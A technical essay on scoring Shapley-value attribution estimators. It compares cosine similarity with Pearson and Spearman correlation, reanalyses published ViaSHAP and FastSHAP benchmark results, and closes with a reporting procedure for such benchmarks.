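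With this approach, a tiny error can still change the ranks, because a feature with an exact value of 0.101 and an estimate of 0.099 becomes zero only in the estimated vector. Setting many features to zero in both vectors can also inflate the correlation when features are ranked by absolute value, as the shared zeros did in the integrated gradients example.

Grouping features whose values are within t of each other doesn't always work. If t = 0.1 and the values are 0, 0.06 and 0.12, the middle feature ties with each of the others, but those two don't tie with each other. Counting pairs avoids this problem. The score is the share of pairs that the estimate puts in the right order, among pairs whose reference values differ by more than t. In the uneven example with t = 0.1, nine pairs remain, each consisting of the top feature and a small one, and the estimate orders all of them correctly.

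The threshold should depend on how the attributions will be used, for example 100 dollars for a model of house prices, and should be the same for every estimator. Setting it from each estimator's own noise would make the test easier for noisier estimators.

### Testing whether a ranking is stable

When no exact values are available, a statistical test can show how much of an estimated ranking to trust. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) develops such tests for estimates that are unbiased and approximately normal, such as averages of many random samples. The tests also assume that the errors for different features are independent, which holds if the estimator draws separate coalitions for each feature. KernelSHAP uses the same coalitions for all features, but the tests still worked in the paper's experiments.

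The test starts with the highest-ranked feature. That feature may rank first partly by luck, so the test corrects for choosing it after seeing the estimates. When the second-ranked feature is the hardest to rule out as the true first, the correction amounts to halving the allowed error rate. At an error rate of 0.05, the gap between the two estimates must then be at least 1.96 times the standard error of their difference. If the estimates are 5 and 4, each with a standard error of 0.3, the ratio is 2.36 and the test confirms the order. If they are 5 and 4.5, the ratio is 1.18 and the order remains uncertain.

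If the top feature passes, the procedure tests the second against every feature below it, and continues down the list until a test fails. A separate version tests only whether the top K features are the right ones, regardless of their order.

The number of samples needed for each of two features is about

n = (z / gap)² × (sᵢ² + sⱼ²)

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the standard deviations of a single sample for each feature and z is 1.96 at an error rate of 0.05. Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples. If s is 1 for every feature in the uneven example, confirming the order of two neighbouring small features takes about 77,000 samples of each. For the top feature and the runner-up, the formula gives less than one sample, so the few needed to estimate the standard errors would be enough.

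Goldwasser and Hooker tried the tests on neural network classifiers for five datasets. They chose 30 inputs from each and ran both KernelSHAP and a simple sampler 50 times per input. The error rate never exceeded the allowed level. On the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features, the tests at an allowed error rate of 0.05 could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. At a rate of 0.2, the median number of confirmed ranks was two and the maximum was six.

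So large attributions can be unstable too. A user who reads only the top three features may be seeing them in an arbitrary order, and a score that ignores the bottom of the list does not solve that problem.

Goldwasser and Hooker also built two estimators that keep sampling until they have confirmed the top K features. SPRT-SHAP, which uses KernelSHAP, confirmed the top five features on all five datasets at error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, but it confirmed their order on only one dataset, and only at 0.2, before its budget ran out. StableSHAP takes its extra samples for pairs whose order is still unclear, and it confirmed both the set and the order on every dataset. For one input from the Adult dataset, the top feature, marital status, was so far ahead that it needed only the initial 100 samples.

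These tests measure sampling noise, so they cannot detect bias. A trained explainer such as FastSHAP always produces the same ranking for the same input, but that ranking can still be wrong, and only a comparison with reference values can show that.

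## How the fixed sum of Shapley values raises cosine similarity

An estimate that satisfies efficiency has the same total as the exact Shapley values, so its mean is correct even if the estimate contains no information about individual features. This shared mean raises the cosine similarity and accounts for nearly all of it when the features have similar values.

### The shared part and the differences

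Write T for the required total, which is 9 in the three-feature game. The reference r is an equal split of this total plus each feature's difference from the mean:

r = (T/d)·1 + u

Here 1 is a vector of ones, and the entries of u sum to zero. An estimate e with the right total has the same first part and its own differences, û:

e = (T/d)·1 + û

The reference (5, 3.5, 0.5) is (3, 3, 3) plus (2, 0.5, −2.5), and the estimate (6, 2, 1) is (3, 3, 3) plus (3, −1, −2).

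The dot product of a vector of ones with u is the sum of u's entries, which is zero, and the same goes for û. So when the two vectors are multiplied out, the cross terms vanish and r·e = T²/d + u·û. The squared lengths are T²/d + |u|² and T²/d + |û|², which gives

cos = (T²/d + u·û) / √[ (T²/d + |u|²)(T²/d + |û|²) ]

In the example T²/d is 27, u·û and |u|² are both 10.5, and |û|² is 14. The cosine is 37.5/√(37.5 × 41), or 0.956 as before. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean from each vector, and both means are T/d, so only the differences remain:

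Pearson = u·û / (|u| |û|) = 10.5/√(10.5 × 14) = 0.866

The shared part can make the cosine positive even when the estimate is very bad. Reversing every difference in the reference gives (1, 2.5, 5.5), which still sums to 9. Its Pearson and Spearman correlations with the reference are both −1, but its cosine is 0.44.

### The score of an equal split

The simplest estimate with the right total is the equal split, which gives every feature T/d. Its û is zero, so its cosine with the reference is

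|T| / (√d |r|)

This is 0.85 for the three-feature game, although (3, 3, 3) contains no information about which feature matters more. The same formula shows when the shared part dominates:

| Reference values | Total | Cosine of an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 3, 2.9 | 9 | 0.9996 |
| 0.15, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.965 |
| The whole numbers from 1 to 10 | 55 | 0.886 |
| 5, 3.5, 0.5 | 9 | 0.849 |
| 10, and nine values from 0.01 to 0.09 | 10.45 | 0.330 |
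| 5, −4, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

An equal split has high cosine similarity to the exact values when those values have the same sign and similar sizes, and low similarity when one feature has most of the credit or when positive and negative values nearly cancel. If the total is zero, there is no shared part and cosine similarity equals Pearson correlation. Null features also lower the similarity of an equal split, because they add to d but not to the length of r. Adding 97 null features to the three-feature game lowers the similarity from 0.85 to 0.15.

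The Shapley values sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline, so their total varies between predictions, even for a single model. A cosine of 0.9 can be good for a prediction close to the baseline but poor for one far from it, and an average over a test set combines both kinds of prediction.

When the shared part is large, it also brings the cosine similarities of different estimators closer together. For example, if two estimates have the same sum and Euclidean norm as the reference (0.15, 0.2, 0.1), and their Pearson correlations with it are 0.5 and 0.9, their cosine similarities are 0.966 and 0.993.

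Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, derived the general link between the two scores. If cᵣ and cₑ are the cosines of the reference and the estimate with an equal split, their formula becomes

cos = cᵣcₑ + Pearson × √(1 − cᵣ²) × √(1 − cₑ²)

So two vectors with positive totals and a Pearson correlation of zero have a positive cosine, equal to cᵣcₑ. For vectors with the same totals and lengths as (5, 3.5, 0.5) and (6, 2, 1), that cosine is 0.69. Egghe and Leydesdorff compared 24 researchers by which of 279 papers cited them. Most entries in their vectors were zero, and a Pearson correlation of zero corresponded to a cosine of only about 0.07 to 0.22.

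The effect could be large in federated learning, where several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. The players are the organisations, and the Shapley value measures each one's contribution. *Scalable Data Point Valuation in Decentralized Learning* (2023) describes cosine similarity to the exact values as the typical measure of accuracy in this field. Organisations with similar data should have similar Shapley values. If the standard deviation of those values is a fifth of their mean, an estimate that gives every organisation the same positive value has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the exact values. *DPVS-Shapley* (2024) also reports Euclidean distance and the largest single difference, and the shared part does not improve either measure.

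### Correcting the toy example

Alkhatib and Boström used a toy example to argue for cosine over L2 distance, but the comparison changes once both estimates have the right total. The reference (0.15, 0.2, 0.1) sums to 0.45. The first estimate, (0.3, 0.45, 0.2), sums to 0.95, so FastSHAP's additive correction subtracts a third of the excess from each entry, giving (0.133, 0.283, 0.033). The second, (0.01, −0.01, 0), sums to zero, so each entry gains 0.15, giving (0.16, 0.14, 0.15).

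| Estimate | L2 distance | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, original | 0.308 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 1 |
| First, corrected | 0.108 | 0.943 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Second, original | 0.271 | −0.131 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second, corrected | 0.079 | 0.956 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Equal split | 0.071 | 0.965 | Undefined | Undefined |

The second estimate now has the higher cosine similarity, 0.956 against 0.943, even though it ranks the most important feature last. The correction raised its cosine by more than 1 without adding any new information about the features. The first estimate still has the higher Spearman correlation, 1 against −0.5. The correction cannot change Spearman because adding the same constant to every entry leaves their order unchanged.

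This holds only when the signed values are ranked. When their absolute values are ranked instead, the correction lowers the second estimate's Spearman correlation from 0.866 to −0.5. The correlation is 0.866 before the correction because 0.01 and −0.01 tie for first place.

The second estimate's higher cosine partly reflects its smaller errors. None of its values is off by more than 0.06, whereas the first estimate overstates the top feature by 0.083 and gives the bottom feature a third of its exact value. Someone who needs the amounts would be better off with the second estimate. It is harder to justify using either estimate instead of the equal split, which has a higher cosine and a smaller distance from the exact values than both.

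The first estimate does badly because its differences from the mean are about 2.5 times too large. Before the correction, this was mostly an error of overall scale, which does not affect cosine. Subtracting a constant corrected the total but left the differences unchanged, which turned an error of scale into an error of direction. For this reference, even an estimate with perfectly proportional differences has a lower cosine than an equal split if those differences are more than about 2.2 times too large.

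Multiplying instead of subtracting would have avoided this reversal. Scaling the first estimate down to a total of 0.45 gives (0.142, 0.213, 0.095), with a cosine of 0.998 and an L2 distance of 0.016. Scaling cannot correct the second estimate because its total is zero. The reversal therefore depends on the additive correction, and Alkhatib and Boström could fairly reply that a different correction would support their original ranking.

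### What the right total is worth

One can defend cosine similarity by arguing that a good estimate should have the right total, so a score may as well reward it. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* calls efficiency, the property that fixes this total, a critical requirement for estimators. A seller who reads the values as dollars would also want them to add up.

Computing the sum of the Shapley values takes only two evaluations of v, one with all the features and one with none, however many features there are. The first is the prediction being explained, which the user normally has already, and the second is often the same for every prediction. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP uses two evaluations for the total and the rest for coalitions in between. It fits the features' differences from an equal split of the total, then adds them to that split. With 12 features and ten evaluations per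 feature, two evaluations go to the total and 118 to the differences.

So missing the correct total is a reason to reject an estimator, but the total cannot help to choose between estimators that all match it.

An experiment by Jethani and colleagues separates the two parts. They trained FastSHAP explainers with and without the additive correction and measured their average L2 distance from converged KernelSHAP values:

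| When the correction was applied | Census data, 12 features | Bankruptcy data, 96 features |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.0501 | 0.0408 |
| Only after training | 0.0406 | 0.0407 |
| During and after training | 0.0229 | 0.0295 |

Correcting the total after training reduced the distance by about a fifth on the census data and hardly at all on the bankruptcy data. The correction lowers the squared error by the squared gap in the total divided by the number of features, d, so the same gap matters less with more features. The explainers in the last two rows both have the right total, so the further drop from 0.0406 to 0.0229 must come from more accurate differences between the features' values. The constraint therefore helped the network learn how to divide the total.

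For images, Jethani and colleagues left the correction out and still got good explanations. They judged the explanations by adding or removing parts of the image in order of estimated importance. Adding the same constant to every part's estimated value would not change that order, so this test could not have detected that the values summed to the wrong total.

### Pearson correlation as a remedy

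The shared part is a multiple of the vector of ones, so subtracting the mean removes it completely. An estimate with the right total cannot be off by the same amount in every entry, so the usual objection to Pearson correlation, that it doesn't detect such an error, does not apply. Pearson correlation can still miss errors in the size of the differences between entries. In the toy example, the corrected first estimate has a Pearson correlation of 0.993 although its differences are 2.5 times too large.

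*SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses Pearson correlation to evaluate a faster relative of KernelSHAP. The method repeatedly samples a small batch of coalitions, solves a regression on it, and blends the result with the previous estimate. Each regression constrains the estimates to sum to the required total, and the algorithm starts by computing the two values that determine this total. On four tabular datasets, the average correlation with KernelSHAP's explanations of individual predictions ranged from 0.911 for Airbnb listings to 0.983 for credit data.

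The Airbnb result could have looked much better with cosine similarity. If the reference resembled the three-feature game and both vectors had the same length, a Pearson correlation of 0.911 would correspond to a cosine of 0.975. The Airbnb scores also measure agreement with KernelSHAP's estimates rather than exact values, so noise in those estimates could have lowered the scores.

Fan and colleagues choose Pearson because the points lie close to a straight line when they plot one method's estimates against another's, and Pearson measures how close. The fixed total is not their reason, but it makes their argument a little stronger than they say. Both sets of estimates have the same mean, so the best-fitting line passes through the point where both equal that mean. The line can therefore differ from the line of equality only in slope, which Pearson does not measure.

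A second score can cover this gap. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains models that predict physical quantities such as temperature or airflow across a region. It uses Pearson correlation to compare the shape of the attributions across the region and normalised root mean squared error to compare their size.

Pearson correlation is also unreliable when the reference values are nearly equal, because u is then tiny and a small error can reverse the correlation, as in the earlier example with 3.1, 3 and 2.9. Egghe and Leydesdorff discuss another objection, from citation research, that adding zeros to both vectors should make them more similar but can lower their Pearson correlation. Null features can have this effect on Shapley values. Adding 97 correctly estimated null features to the corrected first estimate lowers its Pearson correlation from 0.993 to 0.942, while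 its cosine stays at 0.943. The extra zeros pull both means towards zero, which leaves less of the shared part to remove, so Pearson moves towards cosine. With many null features, the choice between the two scores therefore matters less.

Subtracting the mean works here because efficiency determines exactly which direction the vectors share, but it does not always correct cosine similarity. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on vectors that language models produce for sentences. For nine of the 19 models, a few directions dominated the vectors, and a rank-based measure matched the datasets' similarity labels better than cosine did. Removing the dominant directions restored most of cosine's accuracy. Pearson correlation, which is cosine after subtracting each vector's mean, ordered the sentence pairs almost exactly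 as cosine did, so the dominant directions were evidently not the vector of ones.

### Reporting the equal split as a baseline

The other remedy is to keep cosine similarity and report the equal split's score next to it as a baseline. This requires no further model evaluations, since the total and the reference are already known. A cosine of 0.956 looks respectable for the estimate (6, 2, 1), where the baseline is 0.849, but poor for the corrected second toy estimate, where the baseline is 0.965. The baseline should be averaged over the same predictions as the estimator's score, because it can vary greatly from one prediction to another.

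Reporting the two cosines side by side is better than combining them into one score by dividing the estimator's gain over the baseline by the largest possible gain. For (6, 2, 1), that score would be 0.108/0.151, or 0.71. But when the baseline is 0.9996, the largest possible gain is 0.0004, and a trivial error can produce a large negative score. R², which also gives an equal split a score of zero, has the same weakness.

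Spearman needs no such baseline. If there are no ties, a random order has an expected correlation of zero, whatever the total is.

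## How often the two scores pick different winners

In a benchmark, a disagreement between cosine similarity and Spearman correlation matters most when it changes which method comes first. Alkhatib and colleagues published results for ViaSHAP, their network that outputs Shapley values along with its predictions. On 12 of 25 datasets in those results, the method with the highest cosine similarity is not the one with the highest Spearman correlation.

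### The ViaSHAP experiment

For a classifier, ViaSHAP produces one list of values per class, adds up each list, and uses a link function to turn the sums into probabilities. Training minimises the prediction error plus ten times KernelSHAP's squared misfit, estimated from 32 random coalitions per example. Missing features get a fixed baseline value, such as their mean.

Alkhatib and colleagues built four variants. Two are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which learn a weight for each connection and apply the same fixed function at every unit. The other two are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a curve for each connection. The spline KAN builds its curves from polynomial pieces, and the RBF KAN builds them from radial basis functions, which depend only on the distance from a centre. The small MLP has the same layer sizes as the KANs, while the large MLP has wider hidden layers to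 match the spline KAN's number of parameters.

The datasets have 5 to 220 features, and the test sets contain 770 to 41,500 predictions. The reference values are converged estimates from unbiased KernelSHAP. They differ between variants because each variant explains its own predictions.

The table summarises the published scores. The averages, ranks and wins are recomputed from the results for individual datasets, and rank 1 is the best.

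| Variant | Cosine: average | Cosine: average rank | Cosine: wins | Spearman: average | Spearman: average rank | Spearman: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spline KAN | **0.857** | 2.36 | **9** | **0.731** | **1.84** | **11** |
| RBF KAN | 0.814 | 2.68 | 7 | 0.663 | 2.36 | 9 |
| Small MLP | 0.759 | 2.78 | 2, and 1 shared | 0.573 | 3.44 | 1 |
| Large MLP | 0.815 | **2.18** | 6, and 1 shared | 0.662 | 2.36 | 4 |

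Alkhatib and colleagues compare the variants by average rank, which puts the large MLP first by cosine and the spline KAN first by Spearman. The large MLP's lead by cosine depends on using average rank, since the spline KAN has the higher average cosine and beats the large MLP on 13 of the 25 datasets. The spline KAN's average rank is worse because it comes last on five datasets, compared with two for the large MLP.

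The Friedman test checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. With four variants, its statistic must exceed 7.8 to be significant at the 0.05 level. It is about 3.5 for cosine and 20.4 for Spearman, so only the Spearman differences are significant. In the follow-up Nemenyi test, two variants differ significantly if their average ranks are at least about 0.94 apart. By Spearman, the small MLP's average rank is at least 1.08 worse than each of the others, which are within 0.52 of each other. Neither score shows a significant difference among the top three variants, so the change of overall winner could be due to chance.

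### The 12 datasets

The two scores pick different winners on 12 of the 25 datasets. If they were unrelated, they would differ on about three quarters of the datasets, or 19. The table lists the 12 datasets, and each lead is the gap between the two variants named in that row.

| Dataset | Features | Best by cosine | Best by Spearman | Lead in cosine | Lead in Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | Spline KAN | RBF KAN | 0.003 | 0.216 |
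| Adult | 14 | RBF KAN | Spline KAN | 0.061 | 0.027 |
| Electricity | 8 | RBF KAN | Large MLP | 0.058 | 0.010 |
| Elevators | 18 | Large MLP (tied with small) | Spline KAN | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| House 16H | 16 | Large MLP | Spline KAN | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| LHC Identify Jet | 16 | Large MLP | Spline KAN | 0.001 | 0.133 |
| Magic Telescope | 10 | Small MLP | RBF KAN | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| MC1 | 38 | Large MLP | RBF KAN | 0.093 | 0.169 |
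| Mozilla4 | 5 | Large MLP | RBF KAN | 0.031 | 0.058 |
| Phonemes | 5 | Large MLP | RBF KAN | 0.048 | 0.092 |
| Pollen | 5 | Spline KAN | Large MLP | 0.360 | 0.122 |
| Satellite | 36 | RBF KAN | Large MLP | 0.009 | 0.014 |

Many of these disagreements are small. On Abalone and LHC Identify Jet, the variants have nearly equal cosine similarity and differ mainly in Spearman correlation. On Elevators and Satellite, the winner on each score leads by less than 0.02. Only MC1 and Pollen have leads above 0.05 on both scores.

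Most of the leads are also smaller than the published standard deviations. MC1 is the only dataset where both leads exceed the standard deviations of both variants. But these standard deviations measure how much the score varies between predictions, and an average over many predictions is much more precise. On Adult, the spline KAN's cosines have a standard deviation of 0.049, and their average over 2,442 test predictions has a standard error of about 0.001. The choice of test predictions is therefore unlikely to explain the lead of 0.061.

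The larger uncertainty comes from retraining the networks, which could change their Shapley values as well as the errors. The published spreads for the explanation scores don't include this variation. Alkhatib and colleagues did train with five random seeds to measure predictive performance, which varied a lot between seeds for some variants.

The small MLP has the same averages and standard deviations on Helena as on Microaggregation2 for both scores, which may be a copying error. The spline KAN wins on both datasets by both scores, so a correction would change the count of 12 only if the small MLP's true score were high enough to win.

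### Pollen, Adult and PC2

On Pollen, the spline KAN has a higher average cosine similarity than the large MLP (0.952 against 0.592) but a lower average Spearman correlation (0.285 against 0.407). A later table in the paper lists the spline KAN's Spearman correlation as 0.372, which is still lower than the large MLP's. The KAN is therefore the better choice for a user who wants the proportions of the Shapley values, and the MLP for one who wants their order, though neither gets the order right reliably.

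The spline KAN learned almost nothing from Pollen. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, is 0.515, and guessing would give 0.5. Its Shapley values may be nearly equal, or one may dominate the rest, and either pattern can produce a high cosine similarity with a poor Spearman correlation. However, when Alkhatib and colleagues trained the spline KAN without a link function, it reached a Spearman correlation of 0.959 on Pollen with an AUC of only 0.501, so a model that cannot predict the class can still have Shapley values that are easy to rank.

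On Adult, the RBF KAN has the higher cosine (0.992 against 0.931), but the spline KAN has the higher Spearman correlation (0.959 against 0.932). Adult has 14 features, so swapping two with adjacent ranks lowers Spearman by 0.0044, and the spline KAN's lead equals about six such swaps. The difference in cosine is more serious, because even after the best rescaling, the spline KAN's estimates leave 13% of the reference's squared length unexplained, compared with 1.6% for the RBF KAN's. The RBF KAN's explanations therefore look better unless only the order matters.

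On PC2, the spline KAN ranks last by cosine similarity (0.534) but third by Spearman correlation (0.733). The RBF KAN ranks first by both (0.905 and 0.924), so PC2 isn't one of the 12 datasets where the two scores pick different winners.

The link function may contribute to the low cosine on PC2. In a binary classifier with the usual sigmoid link, the network's values add up to the log-odds, while the reference values are computed for the probability. Alkhatib and colleagues note that this can put the two on different scales, and they chose cosine and Spearman partly because neither depends on scale. But the link function can also change the ratios between features' values, which cosine does depend on. For example, if two features add 4 and 2 to the log-odds, starting from a probability of 0.5, their Shapley values for the probability are 0.299 and 0.198, so the ratio falls from 2 to about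 1.5.

The link function preserves the order of the Shapley values if the log-odds are a sum of the features' contributions. When either of two features could be added to a coalition, the one with the larger contribution then always gives the higher probability, so its Shapley value is also higher. In this case the link function can lower the cosine similarity but not the Spearman correlation. If the features interact, it can also change the order.

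Training without the link function gave these results for the spline KAN:

| Dataset | Cosine, with link | Cosine, without | Spearman, with link | Spearman, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC2 | 0.534 | 0.956 | 0.733 | 0.875 |
| MC1 | 0.466 | 0.951 | 0.621 | 0.881 |
| Phonemes | 0.811 | 0.993 | 0.941 | 0.951 |
| Pollen | 0.952 | 0.994 | 0.372 | 0.959 |
| Average of all 25 | 0.857 | 0.952 | 0.734 | 0.871 |

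Phonemes fits the explanation well, because the cosine rises a lot and the Spearman correlation hardly changes. PC2 and MC1 fit it partly. Pollen does not fit, because the link function mainly affected the order there. The comparison is indirect, because removing the link function meant training a new network with new Shapley values.

### Comparisons between two methods

The paper also includes several comparisons between two versions of ViaSHAP and one between ViaSHAP and FastSHAP. Comparing every pair of the four variants treats them equally and gives six pairs per dataset. The table shows how often the two scores pick different winners, excluding ties.

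| Comparison | Cases | Different winners |
|---|---|---|
| A KAN and an MLP | 100 | 37 |
| Two KANs or two MLPs | 47 | 9 |
| With and without a link function | 25 | 1 |
| Baseline output fixed at zero or learned | 20 | 1 |
| With and without the efficiency constraint | 21 | 2 |
| Missing features set to a baseline or averaged over background data | 14 | 0 |
| ViaSHAP and FastSHAP | 22 | 0 |

The case in the fourth row is doubtful. It comes from the Fars dataset, where one model's cosine and Spearman scores, including the standard deviations, are identical to those for Heloc. Another table gives different figures for Fars, and with those figures both scores pick the same winner.

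The comparison of ViaSHAP with FastSHAP is the closest to an ordinary estimator benchmark, because both methods explain the same model and Alkhatib and colleagues score them against the same reference values. FastSHAP wins by both scores on Higgs, Jannis, JM1 and Microaggregation2, and ViaSHAP does on 18 other datasets. The cosines are tied on the remaining three. R² gives the same winner as Spearman on all 25, even when the gaps are as small as on the theorem-proving dataset, where ViaSHAP leads by only 0.002 on both cosine and Spearman.

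The two scores probably disagree so often about the four variants only partly because the variants have different references. In the comparisons of the baseline output and the efficiency constraint, each model also has its own reference and the differences between the models are small, yet the scores agree in 38 of 41 cases. Unlike those comparisons, the four variants include different kinds of network.

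In 29 of the 37 disagreements between KANs and MLPs, the MLP has the higher cosine similarity and the KAN has the higher Spearman correlation. Random error would probably not produce such a lopsided split, though the cases are not independent, since each dataset supplies up to four of them. KANs and MLPs may learn functions whose Shapley values are distributed differently, for instance with more near-ties in one than in the other. They may also make different kinds of error. The published averages are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but training all four architectures to explain a single fixed model could test them.

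The two scores can pick the same winner and still differ widely for the loser. When Alkhatib and colleagues trained ViaSHAP by averaging over background data, its explanations on Phonemes had a Spearman correlation of 0.845, a cosine similarity of 0.347 and an R² of −8.2. This explainer looks fairly good if only the order of the values is considered. Adding the same constant to every value would produce this pattern. Such a constant could arise because the network's values add up to its whole output, while the reference values add up to the output minus its average.

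In other experiments with two Shapley estimators, the same estimator also scored higher overall on both measures. Alkhatib and Boström found that FF-SHAP significantly outperformed FastSHAP by both cosine and Spearman, and ShapPFN's Shapley loss raised both averages in Sena and Azevedo's tests. The reversal between LIME and permutation importance that Rahnama and colleagues reported involved methods that don't all estimate Shapley values.

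### Eleven scores and six treatments

*How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity* (Kara, 2026) compares more scores, in a simulation of how six treatments for class imbalance distort SHAP attributions. Researchers often apply such treatments before or during training when one class is rare, for instance by duplicating examples of that class. The errors in this simulation come from the treatments, whereas an estimator benchmark measures errors from sampling or from a trained explainer.

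Eleven scores each rank the six treatments, and a supplementary table reports the agreement between rankings as Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of treatments that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Six treatments make only 15 pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by 0.13.

| Scores compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in opposite orders |
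|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine and Spearman | 0.73 | 13 | 2 |
| Spearman and L2 distance | 0.07 | 8 | 7 |
| Cosine and L2 distance | −0.20 | 6 | 9 |

Two unrelated rankings of six items would have a tau of 0.73 or more about 3% of the time, so cosine and Spearman probably agree by more than chance. The other two values are close to what unrelated rankings would give. Tau doesn't show whether the winner changed, because two reversed pairs could move the best treatment to third place or leave it first and reorder the others.

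Cosine ranks the treatments in the same order as top-five recall. Spearman gives the same order as rank-biased overlap, which gives extra weight to the top of the list. L1 distance, the sum of the absolute errors, gives the same order as L2. In this simulation, cosine is therefore closer to the rank-based scores than to the distances, even though it is computed from the values.

A treatment that makes all the attributions too large would explain this pattern. Estimators that satisfy efficiency cannot make that error, so Kara's low agreement with L2 may overstate how often using a distance measure would change which of those estimators wins.

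## Choosing and reporting a score in a benchmark

The right score depends on what people will do with the attributions. In data valuation, for example, the players are training examples or the people who supply them, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the data in S. An engineer may use the Shapley values to decide which data to drop, and a company may use the same values to decide how much to pay each supplier.

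Suppose A, B and C in the three-feature game are data suppliers. The estimate (6, 2, 1) has a Spearman correlation of 1 with the exact values, (5, 3.5, 0.5). An engineer who uses the estimate to drop the least useful supplier will correctly drop C. But if the company divides 900 dollars in proportion to the estimate, B gets 200 dollars instead of 350.

Even for someone who needs only the order, the choice of v can matter more than the accuracy of the estimator. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) ranks training examples once by their effect on accuracy and once by their effect on the F1-score, which combines precision and recall. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.95 on the Breast dataset but −0.47 on Credit. The standard error over five sampling runs on Credit was only 0.01, so sampling noise does not explain the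 negative correlation.

Banzhaf values, which give every coalition the same weight, had a tau of 0.87 on Credit. They were not always more stable than Shapley values, which had a tau of 0.67 on the Pol dataset, compared with 0.40 for Banzhaf values. Banzhaf values can be used to choose which examples to drop, but they do not satisfy efficiency, so a company dividing a payment would have to rescale them.

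### Matching the score to the use

When users see a sorted list of features, the score should cover what the list shows. In a fraud-detection study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the screen showed a bar chart of the four features with the largest absolute values, out of 54 in the dataset. An estimate that ranked those four correctly and the other 50 at random would have an expected Spearman correlation of 0.21. Top-4 precision, the order within the four and the share with the right sign describe such a display better. Bars also show proportions, so it is worth adding the squared error of the leading values. *SHAP-IQ* reports a score of this kind for feature interactions. Spearman correlation over all the features suits a screen that lists them all.

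For payments and accounts, the main score should be an error in units of money. A benchmark should report the largest single error alongside the average, because one badly underpaid supplier has a complaint even if the others get the right amount. Doubling every estimate leaves the cosine similarity unchanged, but it doubles the bill if the company pays a fixed rate per unit of value. If the company instead divides a fixed sum in proportion to the estimates, doubling them changes no payment, and cosine similarity is a reasonable second score. *DPVS-Shapley* normalises the contributions before comparing them, which suits this kind of payment.

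When another algorithm uses the attribution vectors, the score should compare them in the same way the algorithm does. Cosine similarity suits a program that finds past cases by the angle between their explanations, and Euclidean distance suits one that clusters explanations by distance. A more direct test is to run the algorithm on both the reference values and the estimates and compare the results.

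Spearman correlation is useful for comparing methods whose scores have different units, such as LIME and KernelSHAP. If the scales differ only by a constant factor, cosine similarity also works, and it preserves proportions. Neither can correct for differences in what the methods measure, which exist in some benchmarks.

### What existing benchmarks score

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) compares many kinds of explanation method, and the software library Quantus provides scores for evaluating them. *shapiq* tests estimators of Shapley values. *GTG-Shapley* (2021) estimates how much each participant contributes in federated learning.

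| Benchmark | What it compares the attributions with | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Coefficients of a logistic regression | Spearman, share of pairs in the right order, four top-k scores |
| Quantus, faithfulness correlation | Changes in the model's output | Pearson by default |
| *shapiq* | Exact Shapley values | MSE, top-five precision |
| *GTG-Shapley* | Exact Shapley values from retrained models | Cosine distance, Euclidean distance, largest single difference |

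On HELOC, a credit dataset, Agarwal and colleagues report an average Spearman correlation with the model's coefficients of 0.946 for LIME and 0.291 for SHAP. SHAP's low score is weak evidence of estimation error. Shapley values for a linear model also depend on how far each feature is from its mean, so even exact values would usually not rank the features by their coefficients. The plain gradient of a logistic regression scores 1 because it is proportional to the coefficients.

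The benchmark also includes random attributions, which help to interpret the other scores. Random attributions have a Spearman correlation near 0 but put half of all pairs in the right order. The paper describes its top-k overlap score as covering every possible k, so with 23 features, random attributions should average about 0.52. They score 0.149, which suggests that the calculation covered only values of k up to about six.

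The faithfulness correlation in Quantus replaces randomly chosen features with baseline values and correlates their attributions with the effect on the output, so it needs no Shapley values. In the three-feature game, removing A, B or C from the full set lowers the output by 6, 5 or 1. The Pearson correlation with these drops is 0.990 for the exact Shapley values, 0.929 for (4, 5, 0) and 0.786 for (6, 2, 1). The estimate (4, 5, 0) therefore scores higher than (6, 2, 1), although (6, 2, 1) has the better Spearman correlation with the exact values. The drops themselves, (6, 5, 1), would score 1, which is higher than the score of the exact Shapley values. Quantus also has functions for comparing estimates with reference values by cosine similarity, Spearman correlation and several distances.

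A low Spearman correlation is sometimes the desired result. DEEL's *Model Randomization Metric* compares explanations before and after randomising a model's parameters, and a low correlation between them shows that the explanations depend on what the model learned.

*GTG-Shapley* uses ten participants who share images of handwritten digits, and it computes the reference values by retraining a model for every coalition. The method rebuilds each coalition's model from stored updates, so its scores combine sampling error with the effect of rebuilding models instead of retraining them. It also skips training rounds that improve the model very little, which can make the values sum to too little. If every participant's value is too low by the same proportion, Euclidean distance reflects the shortfall but cosine distance does not.

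In one of the five settings, all ten participants had the same number of images of each digit, so an equal split should already have a cosine similarity close to 1.

### A reporting procedure

A benchmark report can follow these steps:

1. Describe the game, including the model output and the treatment of missing features.
2. State how the reference was computed. For a sampler, give the number of samples and the stopping rule.
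3. Run a sampled reference twice with different random seeds, and score the two runs against each other.
4. Score an equal split of the total on the same predictions.
5. State whether the ranks follow signed or absolute values, and explain the treatment of ties, constant vectors and multiple classes.
6. Report the spread over predictions and the worst cases as well as the mean.
7. Add one score for the size of the errors, such as relative squared error or an absolute error in the units of the output.

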